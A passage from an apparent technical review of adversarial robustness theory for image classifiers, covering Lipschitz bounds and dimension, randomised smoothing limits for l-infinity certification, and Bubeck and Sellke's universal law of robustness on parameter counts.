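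Linear interpolation can also be steeper than the proof assumes. For example, if two points labeled −1 are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and one labeled +1 is at (0, 0.1), then every pair is at least 1 apart and no pair requires a slope above 2. But the linear function on the triangle they form rises from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.1, so its slope is 20. The McShane extension, which takes the minimum of a set of cones, fits the same points with a slope of 2, so using it instead repairs this part of the proof.

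For data spread evenly through the ball, the theorem's rate of n^(1/d) is also attainable with random points, if the fit is allowed to miss a few of them. For a small share q, setting aside every training point that has another within a distance of (q/n)^(1/d) removes at most a share q of the points on average. Some function with L = 2·(n/q)^(1/d) fits all the others exactly, and the points set aside add at most 4q to the training error. With n = 50,000, d = 10 and q = 0.01, L is about 9.3 and the training error is at most about 0.04. An exact fit could need an L of about 17, because it must also fit the closest pair of points. So for evenly spread data, the extra room in higher dimensions does make flatter fits possible.

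### When the data vary in fewer directions

Images are not spread evenly through the space of all pixel values. The simplest model of such data is a flat disc of radius 1 and dimension k inside the d-dimensional ball, with k at least 3. The proof uses d only to count the small balls needed to cover the inputs. Covering the disc takes at most (12L/u)^k balls instead of (12L/u)^d. The remaining steps are the same and give a lower bound of order ε·n^(1/k), with k also replacing d in K. A function's Lipschitz constant on the full space is at least as large as its constant on the disc, so the bound holds for L in the full space.

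If k stays the same, raising d does not change this bound. The original n^(1/d) bound still holds for such data, but it is weaker than necessary, and the drop from n^(1/k) to n^(1/d) occurs only because the original bound does not account for the shape of the data.

The right k for real images is uncertain. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, applied three estimation methods to each of two data sets. They got 9, 28 and 32 for CIFAR-10 and 38, 13 and 15 for MNIST, so which data set has more dimensions depends on the method. With 50,000 images, n^(1/k) is 3.3 for k = 9 and 1.4 for k = 32, compared with 1.0035 for the full 3,072 coordinates. Ten times as much data would raise it by 29% for k = 9 and 7% for k = 32, but by less than 0.1% for the full coordinates. The curse of big data is therefore more relevant to images than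 their pixel count suggests, although the constants still make the bound too small to rule anything out at this sample size.

### Padding inputs with extra coordinates

For large data sets, Wu and colleagues suggest either padding the data with extra coordinates or using less training data. They report no experiment on either suggestion. They call the extra coordinates "special covariates" but don't specify what these should contain.

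Using less data would help little. With k = 20, cutting 50,000 images to 5,000 lowers n^(1/k) only from 1.72 to 1.53. Discarding 90% of the data is a large sacrifice for that reduction, and Wu and colleagues prove that for some distributions a smooth learner with too few samples must be inaccurate. The theorem assumes that the model fits the noise, so it doesn't apply to a model that avoids doing so, and that model can still train on all the data.

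The effect of padding the data with extra coordinates depends on what those coordinates contain. Zeros leave the smallest possible L unchanged, but they can still lower the theorem's bound. For three-dimensional data with n = 50,000, adding 97 zeros to each point reduces the lower bound from 0.021ε to 0.0014ε. This fifteenfold drop doesn't reflect any gain in robustness, so the bound shouldn't be used as a measure of robustness.

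Adding random coordinates separates the training points. Suppose two training images with opposite labels are 0.2 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so no classifier can have a safe radius above 0.1 at both. If we append to each training image its own random vector of length 1, in several thousand extra coordinates, the vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and the two images end up about 1.43 apart. A classifier can then be safe against changes of about 0.7 at every training point, and L ≈ 1.5 is enough to fit any labels, even contradictory labels on duplicate images.

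The difficulty is that a new image has no random vector. If its extra coordinates are set to zero, it is at least 1 away from every padded training point, which is more than half the separation. The McShane extension therefore labels every new image +1, while the mirrored extension labels every new image −1. Both extensions fit the training data perfectly and have the same small L. Attaching a fresh random vector to the new image gives the same result, because that vector is nearly perpendicular to all the others.

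The average of the two extensions does better, since it classifies each input by its nearest training point. All the random vectors have length 1, so padding a new image with zeros doesn't change which training point is nearest. The classifier therefore gives the same answers as the nearest-neighbour rule without padding, and an attacker who alters only the original pixels needs the same change to fool either one.

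An attacker who can also alter the added coordinates needs a much smaller change. Suppose the first image of the close pair is presented again as a new input, with zeros in the extra coordinates, and no other training image is nearby. Its nearest neighbour is its own training copy. A change of about 0.014, towards the other image's random vector and away from its own, makes the other image the nearest and flips the answer. Without padding the attacker needed 0.1, about seven times as much. The padded classifier is therefore flatter and safer at the training points, but more fragile when the same picture is presented as a new input.

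Haldar and colleagues prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on ordinary examples until they converge. The data lie in clusters with few intrinsic dimensions, and each cluster has its own random shift in the full space, much like a padding vector shared by all its members. The network learns weights that respond to these shifts. On ordinary inputs the weights act like harmless constants, but an attacker can use them to change the output. As the gap between d and k grows, smaller attacks suffice, and their ℓ∞ size tends to zero. *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2021) relies on a similar geometric idea, that each direction in which the data don't vary gives an attacker another way to change the input.

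In this setting, even adding coordinates that are always zero in the data may make a classifier easier to attack. Haldar and colleagues point out that if the data have no component in the unused directions, the corresponding weights vanish once training has fully converged. Real training stops earlier, so weights left over from the random starting values can remain. They have no effect while the added coordinates are zero, but an attacker who can change those coordinates can exploit them.

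A designer might instead compute the new coordinates from the image, so that every new image gets its own and the attacker can't set them separately. This can't improve the best possible L with respect to the original pixels. The computation and the classifier together form a function of the original image, and that function fits the original labels, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2/s, where s is the original separation. If the padding moves two close images far apart, the computation that produces it must be steep between them, and the attacker can exploit that steepness by changing the pixels.

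New measurements are the only exception to this argument, because they can distinguish cases that looked alike before. Peng and Yang, for example, trained a network on data from 300 cars to predict fuel consumption, first with weight and horsepower alone and then with all the available features, and tested it on 92 other cars. With two features, the error under attack more than doubled between epochs 30 and 1,000, from 1.31 to 3.04, while the ordinary error rose by only 14%. With all the features, both errors were lower and the error under attack grew less. Peng and Yang consider this consistent with a benefit from higher dimension, but note that the added features are informative. Since the experiment changed both the room between points and the information about each car, it doesn't show which change helped. Adding the same number of uninformative features would have separated the two effects.

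## How much does an attacker gain from having more coordinates to change?

Extra coordinates can move training points apart, but an attacker can change the extra coordinates too. For a linear classifier we can calculate exactly how much this helps the attacker.

### The linear argument

In Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, a linear classifier answers according to the sign of a score w·x + b. An attacker who moves every coordinate by r, following the signs of the weights, shifts the score by

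$$r\,\|w\|_1 = r\sum_{i=1}^d |w_i| ,$$

while an attacker who is limited to a Euclidean length of r can shift it by only r·‖w‖₂, which is r times the square root of the sum of squared weights. Dividing the score by these rates gives the distance from x to the decision boundary, where the answer flips:

$$\mathrm{dist}_\infty = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad \mathrm{dist}_2 = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

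The formula also explains why random noise is much weaker than an attack. If every coordinate moves up or down by r at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by about r·‖w‖₂. With equal weights, an attack shifts the score √d times as far, which is 28 times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 388 times for a photograph with 150,528 coordinates. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and an attack that changed each pixel by 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. Training on random noise is a poor defence. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random changes of 0.25 per pixel, and 17.9% after training on attacked digits.

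### Attacks on some of the coordinates

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) measured how attacks on trained networks weaken when the attacker may change only a random subset of the coordinates. For a linear score, a random tenth of the coordinates accounts on average for a tenth of the sum of absolute weights. An ℓ∞ attacker limited to those coordinates should therefore need ten times the radius to change the score by the same amount, while an ℓ2 attacker should need only √10 ≈ 3.2 times. The measured success rates followed this rule closely for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, success fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the coordinates.

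This suggests that networks respond to small changes roughly as linear functions do. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial example lie in different regions, with more region boundaries along the attack direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but the finding is compatible with a roughly linear response, because a network's output can change slope slightly at many boundaries and still rise almost in proportion to the distance moved.

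Godfrey and colleagues suggest that limiting the attacker to some number of coordinates is effectively the same as having data with only that many coordinates. Their experiments don't show this, because they kept each trained network fixed. A network trained on fewer coordinates would have different weights, and its training points would be at different distances from each other.

### Tanay and Griffin's reply

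Tanay and Griffin (2016) object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the linear argument accounts only for the change in the score. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as d grows, the score w·x also grows in proportion to d. The ratio of the change to the score therefore stays constant, and so does the change per coordinate that the attacker needs.

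Researchers tested whether extra coordinates help an attacker by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which multiplies the number of coordinates by 51, and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a change of ℓ2 length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, and the altered digits looked equally distorted.

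The new pixels in this test were interpolations of the old ones, so each pixel carried about as much evidence about the digit as before. The result can differ if each coordinate carries less evidence. Suppose every coordinate averages +a for one class and −a for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the classifier adds up all the coordinates.

- If a stays fixed, the typical score is a·d and the attacker can shift it by r·d, so the attacker needs r ≈ a whatever the dimension. The noise in the score grows only like √d, so extra coordinates make the classifier more accurate at no cost in robustness.
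- If a shrinks so that a·√d stays at 3, the accuracy is 99.9% at every dimension. But a is then 0.054 at d = 3,072 and 0.0077 at d = 150,528, and a change of that size in every coordinate is enough to bring a typical input to the boundary.

Adding coordinates therefore helps an ℓ∞ attacker when the same total evidence is spread across more of them. The linear argument fixes the size of the weights but does not determine how much evidence each coordinate carries.

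Tanay and Griffin also constructed a set of 10,000-pixel images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random static, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the static and weight the right half evenly. To reach its boundary, an attacker must turn the right half mid-grey, which changes each of 5,000 pixels by 0.5. A person would also find the resulting image ambiguous.

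Their own explanation is that adversarial examples exist when the boundary lies close to the data. For two classes of equal size, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show that the average signed ℓ2 distance from the training images to a linear boundary is

$$\tfrac12\,\|c_1-c_2\|_2\,\cos\theta ,$$

where c₁ and c₂ are the average images of the classes and θ is the angle between the weight vector and the line joining them. At θ = 0 the distance is half the gap between the averages, and at 89 degrees it is less than 2% of that. If the boundary tilts towards a direction in which the images hardly vary, the classifier's answers hardly change, but a small step in that direction can now cross the boundary. In their experiments on pairs of MNIST digits, classifiers tilted in this way to fit a few awkward training images, and a penalty on large weights reduced the tilt.

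Tanay and Griffin describe this mechanism as independent of dimension. The formula contains no d, but the angle and the gap between the averages can both depend on it. A harmless tilt is impossible when the data vary strongly in every direction, but possible when some directions are unused. This fits the finding of Haldar and colleagues that a larger gap between d and k makes attacks easier.

### The attacker's reach and the distance between points

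We can make the same comparison without choosing a classifier, by comparing the length of an attack with the distance between data points. A change of 8/255 in every coordinate has an ℓ2 length of 1.74 at d = 3,072 and 12.2 at d = 150,528, a sevenfold increase. Two random points in the unit cube have a mean squared difference of 1/6 per coordinate, so they are about √(d/6) apart. This distance also grows sevenfold, from 22.6 to 158. The ratio of attack length to distance is therefore (8/255)·√6 ≈ 0.077 at every dimension.

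Other conventions make the same geometry look very different. The table gives the ratio of the attacker's reach to the typical distance between random points, drawn either from the unit cube or from the surface of a ball of radius 1. On the ball's surface, nearly all pairs are about 1.41 apart.

| Data | Attack | Ratio at d = 3,072 | Ratio at d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cube | 8/255 in every coordinate | 0.077 | 0.077 |
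| Unit cube | ℓ2 length of 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.0032 |
| Ball of radius 1 | ℓ2 length of 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Ball of radius 1 | 8/255 in every coordinate | 1.2 | 8.6 |

The last row combines an attack radius meant for photographs in the cube with points in a ball of radius 1. This mismatch makes dimension look like a curse, whereas in the second row it looks like a blessing. A point on the surface of the ball has coordinates of typical size 1/√d, or 0.018 at d = 3,072, so a change of 0.031 per coordinate is larger than a typical coordinate. To move photographs from the cube into the ball, we have to divide every pixel value by about √d/2. We also have to divide the attack radius by the same factor, which returns the ratio to 0.077.

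The first row naturally describes photographs with more pixels and the same range of brightness. By this measure, higher dimension neither helps nor hurts the attacker, as long as the extra pixels also differ between images.

### Guarantees in the wrong norm

The argument that a smooth fit exists also holds against an ℓ∞ attacker if we measure both the separation and L in the ℓ∞ norm, because the McShane extension works with any distance. The CIFAR-10 training images have an ℓ∞ separation of 0.212, which gives L = 9.4 and a safe radius of more than three times the usual attack radius. The dimension d doesn't appear in this calculation.

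Measuring robustness in ℓ2 and then converting to ℓ∞ can underestimate the ℓ∞ radius by up to a factor of √d. A classifier that is safe up to an ℓ2 distance of R withstands changes of up to R/√d per coordinate, because those changes have an ℓ2 length of at most R. Its true ℓ∞ radius could be anywhere between R/√d and R.

Among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that Risse and colleagues measured, the closest pair from different classes was 3.61 apart in ℓ2, so no classifier can be robust at both images beyond an ℓ2 radius of 1.81. Spread evenly, this is a change of 0.033 per coordinate, barely above the attack radius of 8/255. In Tiny ImageNet, the closest pair was 5.24 apart. Half of that is 2.62, less than the 3.48 length of a change of 8/255 in all 12,288 coordinates. An ℓ2 calculation would therefore wrongly rule out a classifier that is robust at both images. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.27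 in both collections, which allows a safe radius of 0.135, over four times the attack radius. The ℓ2 calculation is too pessimistic because it also guards against changes that the ℓ∞ attacker cannot make, such as changing three pixel values from 0 to 1, for which a length of 1.74 is enough.

### Randomised smoothing

The conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ became a practical problem for randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into one with a provable safe radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the first exact analysis of randomised smoothing. To classify an image, the method makes many copies of it, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to every coordinate of each copy, and runs an ordinary network, the base classifier, on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns the base classifier's most common answer.

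Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier gives the winning answer on a share p of noisy copies. The smoothed classifier's answer is then safe within an ℓ2 radius of

$$R = \tau\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so noise of τ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst base classifier consistent with p. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Among all regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, the share falls most for a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/τ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. Equivalently, Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/τ, however steep the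 base classifier is.

Smoothing requires the base classifier to recognise noisy images. In 2019 it was the only certified method that worked on full-resolution ImageNet photographs. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results, using the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are classified correctly, with a proof that the answer stays the same throughout the radius. The last column is the radius divided by √150,528 ≈ 388.

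| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Converted ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

The first row's guarantee covers changes of only a third of one brightness step. Covering changes of 8/255 would require R = 12.2, and even with p = 0.99 the noise would need a standard deviation of 5.2, on pixels that range from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, a standard deviation of 0.75 would be enough.

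### Why better noise does not remove the barrier

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give similar guarantees in other norms, but three papers from 2020 showed that no choice of noise avoids the factor of √d for the ℓ∞ norm.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, in effect apply the linear argument to the base classifier. Imagine a base classifier that adds up all the coordinates of the noisy image and compares the sum with a threshold. If the noise is independent with standard deviation τ, its sum has a standard deviation of τ·√d, so the threshold that gives a share p lies at some multiple c of τ·√d. An attacker who adds r to every coordinate moves the sum by r·d, and the smoothed answer flips once

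$$r\,d > c\,\tau\sqrt d, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r > \frac{c\,\tau}{\sqrt d}.$$

A certificate that uses only p must also hold for this base classifier, so it can't exceed c·τ/√d. At p = 0.99, c is 2.33 for Gaussian noise, and Kumar and colleagues prove that it is at most about 7.1 for any independent, symmetric and continuous noise, so other noise of this kind could at most roughly triple the radius. Uniform noise between −b and b does worse in high dimension, because its certified radius is always below 2b/d.

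*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to noise that is correlated between pixels. For a guarantee to hold for every base classifier, the noise distributions around the original and shifted images must largely overlap for every allowed shift. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift an image by a length of order r·√d in each of at least d/2 perpendicular directions, so the noise needs a variance of order r²·d along each one. By Pythagoras' theorem, these variances add up to a total of order r²·d², or an average of r²·d per pixel. The standard deviation of the noise in a typical pixel must therefore grow like r·√d.

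Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, go further and let the noise depend on the image. They prove that no smoothing method that uses only the label probabilities can certify a useful classifier at ℓ∞ radii above order 1/√d. Collecting more information about the base classifier can get around this limit, but the algorithm they cite for doing so was 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a survey, lists double sampling as another possible remedy and notes that little work had tried to solve the problem.

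*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that even the certified ℓ2 radius shrinks as the dimension d grows, citing an upper bound with a factor of 5/√d. But the bound multiplies this factor by the radius of a ball that contains a share p of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation τ, that radius is about τ·√d, so the bound stays near 5τ at every dimension.

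### Whether larger images tolerate more noise

These results limit the certified radius for a given amount of noise, so it matters whether τ can grow with d. Yang, Duan and colleagues call a smoothing method useful only if some base classifier can still tell apart any two inputs at an ℓ∞ distance of 1 after the noise is added. Such inputs include two images that differ only in one pixel value, which is 0 in one image and 1 in the other. The noise has to stay moderate, however large d is, for a classifier to detect that difference. But classifying photographs rarely depends on one pixel, and a classifier can average out the noise over many pixels.

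Cohen and colleagues made this point about resolution, and Blum and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side. They raised the noise in proportion to √d, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and the curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar at all three sizes. They present this as support for their theorem, since the noise had to grow. The similar curves also show that the extra noise did little harm, because the enlarged images contained the same picture in more pixels.

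Any ℓ∞ guarantee for small images carries over to large ones if the classifier first shrinks them by averaging blocks of pixels, because a change of at most r per pixel changes each average by at most r. The barrier therefore matters most when the class depends on fine detail that averaging would remove. Blum and colleagues suggest combining smoothing with other ways of reducing dimension, such as principal component analysis, which replaces the pixels with a few weighted sums of all of them. But the same attack can change each sum by up to r·√d, so an ℓ∞ guarantee doesn't automatically carry over. *It Is All About Data* adds that reducing the dimension can also reduce the separation between classes.

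### Certified ℓ∞ robustness in 2026

Smoothing did well on small images with a small attack radius, despite the barrier. Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at an attack radius of 2/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.435. The best method without smoothing in their comparison reached 54.0%.

Recent work on certified ℓ∞ training often uses other methods, such as interval bounds, which track how far each unit's value could move, layer by layer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares several of these on CIFAR-10 at radii of 2/255 and 8/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the same two radii for CIFAR-10, but only 1/255 for Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels a side. Changing every coordinate by 1/255 in Tiny ImageNet gives the same ℓ2 length, 0.435, as changing every coordinate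 by 2/255 in CIFAR-10. This doesn't show that higher dimension requires a smaller radius, since Tiny ImageNet also has many more classes.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods based on Lipschitz constants the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These methods include networks built from ℓ∞ distances. Each unit in these networks has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm by construction, so they avoid the loss from converting an ℓ2 guarantee to an ℓ∞ one.

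Certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy under the strongest attack, and Brau and colleagues put the best measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%. The network that reached 74% trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling law fitted in the same work levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations. Generated images also help Lipschitz-bounded networks, and one study cited by Brau and colleagues found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Since the CIFAR-10 training images are far enough apart to allow a much larger safe radius, a lack of room between them doesn't explain why these accuracies are so low.

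## How many parameters does a smooth fit need as dimension grows?

The networks may also be too small to fit the data smoothly. For inputs that spread out in all d directions, Bubeck and Sellke prove that a smooth fit to n training examples with noisy labels needs about nd parameters, as many as there are pixel values in the training set. The number of parameters needed therefore grows with dimension.

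### Isoperimetry

The theorem assumes a property called isoperimetry. Inputs have it, with constant c, if every bounded function f with ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)\quad\text{for all } t\ge 0 .$$

A smooth function therefore stays within about L·√(c/d) of its mean on almost all inputs. For random points on a sphere of radius 1, c is about 1. At d = 3,072, a function with L = 1 differs from its mean by 0.1 or more on fewer than one input in two million. At d = 10, the formula's bound on this probability is above 1, so it is uninformative.

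Normal distributions with variance 1/d in every coordinate, cubes scaled to diameter 1, and some curved surfaces also satisfy isoperimetry with a moderate c. The theorem covers mixtures of a limited number of such distributions, for example one cluster per class.

Photographs probably don't satisfy isoperimetry with c near 1. Suppose the average brightness of a photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.1 across photographs. If we shrink the cube of all images to fit in a ball of radius 1, twice the average brightness is a function with L = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Isoperimetry limits the standard deviation of such a function to 2·√(c/d), so c must be at least d/100. The theorem depends on d/c, which would then be at most 100, no matter how many pixels the photographs have.

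### The universal law of robustness

Take a class of functions with p adjustable parameters, isoperimetric inputs and noisy labels between −1 and 1. According to Bubeck and Sellke's universal law of robustness, with high probability every function in the class that fits below the noise level has an L of at least order

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} ,$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. To keep L constant, p must be about nd. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million.

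Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves the law again with explicit constants. If n·ε² is at least 4,096·ln(16/η), then with probability at least 1 − η every such fit satisfies

$$L\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cQ}},\qquad Q=p\ln\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac{16}{\eta}.$$

Here W is the width of the range of parameter settings, and J is the largest ratio of a change in output to a change in parameters. Both are at least 1.

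These constants make the bound too weak to use on CIFAR-10. With n = 50,000 and η = 0.05, the condition holds only for ε above 0.69, which requires nearly random labels. Even then, with c = 1, the network must have fewer than about 600 parameters for the bound to exceed the ε/2 that holds for any function on a ball of radius 1. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the law is mainly useful for showing how L must change with n, d and p.

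The law restricts only models that fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a learner could avoid it by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level.

### Why few smooth functions fit noise

The proof is easiest to follow for an exact fit to coin-flip labels of +1 and −1. Let f be a function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data are drawn, and suppose its mean is zero or below. Wherever f equals +1, it is at least 1 above its mean, and a random data point lands in such a place with probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half of the training points have the label +1, and f has to equal +1 at all of them. If the mean is above zero, the same argument applies to the label −1.

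For n = 50,000 random points on the sphere in 3,072 dimensions and L = 5, the probability of fitting each of the 25,000 points is at most 4·10⁻²⁷, and the probability of fitting all of them is below 10⁻⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

A network class can contain a function that fits despite these odds, because it contains many functions. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, p parameters give at most 2^(32p) different networks. The expected number of networks that fit is at most this count multiplied by the probability that a single network fits. It stays far below 1 unless p is at least about 68,000. For L = 1.5, the same calculation gives about 770,000 parameters. Without any limit on L, each function matches the coin flips with probability at most 2^(−50,000), and the calculation gives only about 1,600 parameters.

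Two more steps lead to the general theorem.

- A looser fit still has to follow the noise. Let zᵢ be the noise in the i-th label. If the training error is at most σ² − ε, the average of f(xᵢ)·zᵢ is very likely to be at least ε/4. For one fixed function, the deviations of f from its mean are of size L·√(c/d). The noise multiplies them by random amounts that average zero, so their average over n points is only about L·√(c/(nd)). The probability that it reaches order ε is roughly exp(−ε²nd/(cL²)).
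- Real-valued parameters give infinitely many functions, so the proof covers the parameter settings with a fine grid. Every function in the class is close to one on the grid, and the logarithm of the number of grid points is about p·ln(WJ/ε).

The size of the weights affects only this logarithm, so the law still holds if the weights grow like any fixed power of n and d. Networks with three or more layers do need some limit on their weights, since Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with enormous weights that violates the law. Compressing a large network afterwards doesn't avoid the law, because the number of nonzero parameters replaces p and the size of the original network adds only a logarithmic factor.

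### A sum of bumps with n(d+1) parameters

For random points on the sphere, Bubeck and Sellke also give a construction that matches the law. It places a bump on each training point:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,g(\|x-x_i\|),$$

where g is 1 at distance zero and falls to 0 before the bump reaches any other training point. Storing the d coordinates and the label of every point takes n(d+1) numbers, and these are the function's only parameters. In the CIFAR-sized example, the closest two points are about 1.33 apart. Cone-shaped bumps with half that radius don't overlap, and their slope is about 1.5.

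With fewer parameters, we have to store each point less precisely. We can project all points onto a fixed subspace with p/n dimensions and place the bumps there. The projection shrinks distances by a factor of about √(p/(nd)), so the bumps have to be narrower and L rises to order √(nd/p). This works as long as the subspace has at least on the order of log n dimensions. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the trade-off is as follows.

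| Dimensions kept | Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 154 million | 1 |
| 768 | 38 million | 2 |
| 192 | 9.6 million | 4 |
| 48 | 2.4 million | 8 |

Up to constant and logarithmic factors, no class with this many parameters can fit such data with a smaller L. The construction doesn't make the fit accurate on new inputs, because isoperimetry keeps any function with a small L nearly constant there.

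### What dimension costs and what it saves

The n^(1/d) bound falls as d grows because it applies to any function, and extra dimensions leave more room between the points. The universal law assumes a model of limited size. In high dimension, a flat function through the points exists, but specifying it takes more parameters. A fit below the noise level must satisfy both bounds. The table shows their main factors, without constants, for n = 50,000 and a model with 10 million parameters.

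| Dimension d | n^(1/d) | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.95 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 3,072 | 1.0035 | 3.9 |
| 150,528 | 1.0001 | 27 |

At this size, the larger of the two factors falls as d grows to about 220, then rises. The exact turning point means little because the constants differ, but the pattern shows that adding dimensions can help at first and then hurt when p is fixed.

The cost also depends on the scale of the inputs. The law concerns points at a distance of about 1 from the centre, whereas the cube of all images has a radius of √d/2. Suppose we want a Lipschitz guarantee against changes of ℓ2 length r to the original pixel values. After shrinking the cube to radius 1, L may be as large as √d/(2r), and setting √(nd/p) equal to this gives

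$$p\approx 4nr^2 .$$

The dimension cancels, so for r = 0.5 the law requires only about n parameters, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10. The requirement grows with dimension when the attack's ℓ2 length grows as √d, as it does when every coordinate changes by 8/255. Then p is about nd/254, which is 600,000 for CIFAR-10 and 30 million for the same number of photographs with 150,528 coordinates each. The law requires the full nd parameters only when the safe radius is comparable to the distance between random points, which is far larger than the usual attacks.

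A smaller network might still resist these attacks, since a large L doesn't prove that a network is fragile.

### Estimates for real data

Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law also holds with the intrinsic dimension k in place of d, and they prove this for some curved surfaces. For CIFAR-10, k = 20 would reduce the requirement from 154 million parameters to one million. Estimates of k range from 9 to 32, which would require 450,000 to 1.6 million parameters. The scale of the data also matters, because a sphere of radius r below 1 behaves as if its dimension were d/r².

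Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with experiments on MNIST by Madry and colleagues (2018), in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives an estimate of one to ten million parameters, compared with tens of thousands under the classical rule of one parameter per training point. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The law concerns training error and L in the ℓ2 norm, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks.

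"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust fit to ImageNet needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. Robust networks of the time had between 100 million and one billion parameters, so the paper suggests that they might have been too small. But an intrinsic dimension of about 40, which the paper also cites, would give 560 million parameters, which is within that range. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which is uncertain.

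Wu and colleagues interpret similar data the opposite way. They report that models with one million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10, and suggest that p of order n may be enough. But one million is 20n, which is also nk for k = 20, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two laws.

### A version for arbitrary data

Wu and colleagues prove a version of the law without isoperimetry. Their Theorem 3.4 covers any distribution in a ball of radius 1, in any norm. With probability at least 1 − η, every fit below the noise level in a class with p parameters satisfies

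$$L\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{32}\sqrt{\frac{n}{p\ln(36WJ/\varepsilon)+\ln(2/\eta)}} .$$

Without isoperimetry, the main factor is √(n/p) instead of √(nd/p). The proof can use only the fact that f varies by at most 2L across the ball, so f may deviate from its mean by order L instead of L/√d, which removes the factor of √d.

Some distributions allow a smooth fit with only about n parameters. In one example, every input is one of d perpendicular vectors of length 1, with d so large that repeats among the n training inputs are rare. Each vector has a fixed list of n random signs, and a weighted sum of those signs gives its predicted label. The same n adjustable weights apply to every vector, and they can almost always be chosen to reproduce any labels at n different inputs. The fitted function has a cone-shaped bump of radius 0.71 around each vector, whose height is that vector's sum, clipped to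 between −1 and 1. This function has n parameters and an L of at most 1.41. The inputs violate isoperimetry, because a function that is +1 at half of the vectors and −1 at the other half can have the same L without being near its mean of zero at any input.

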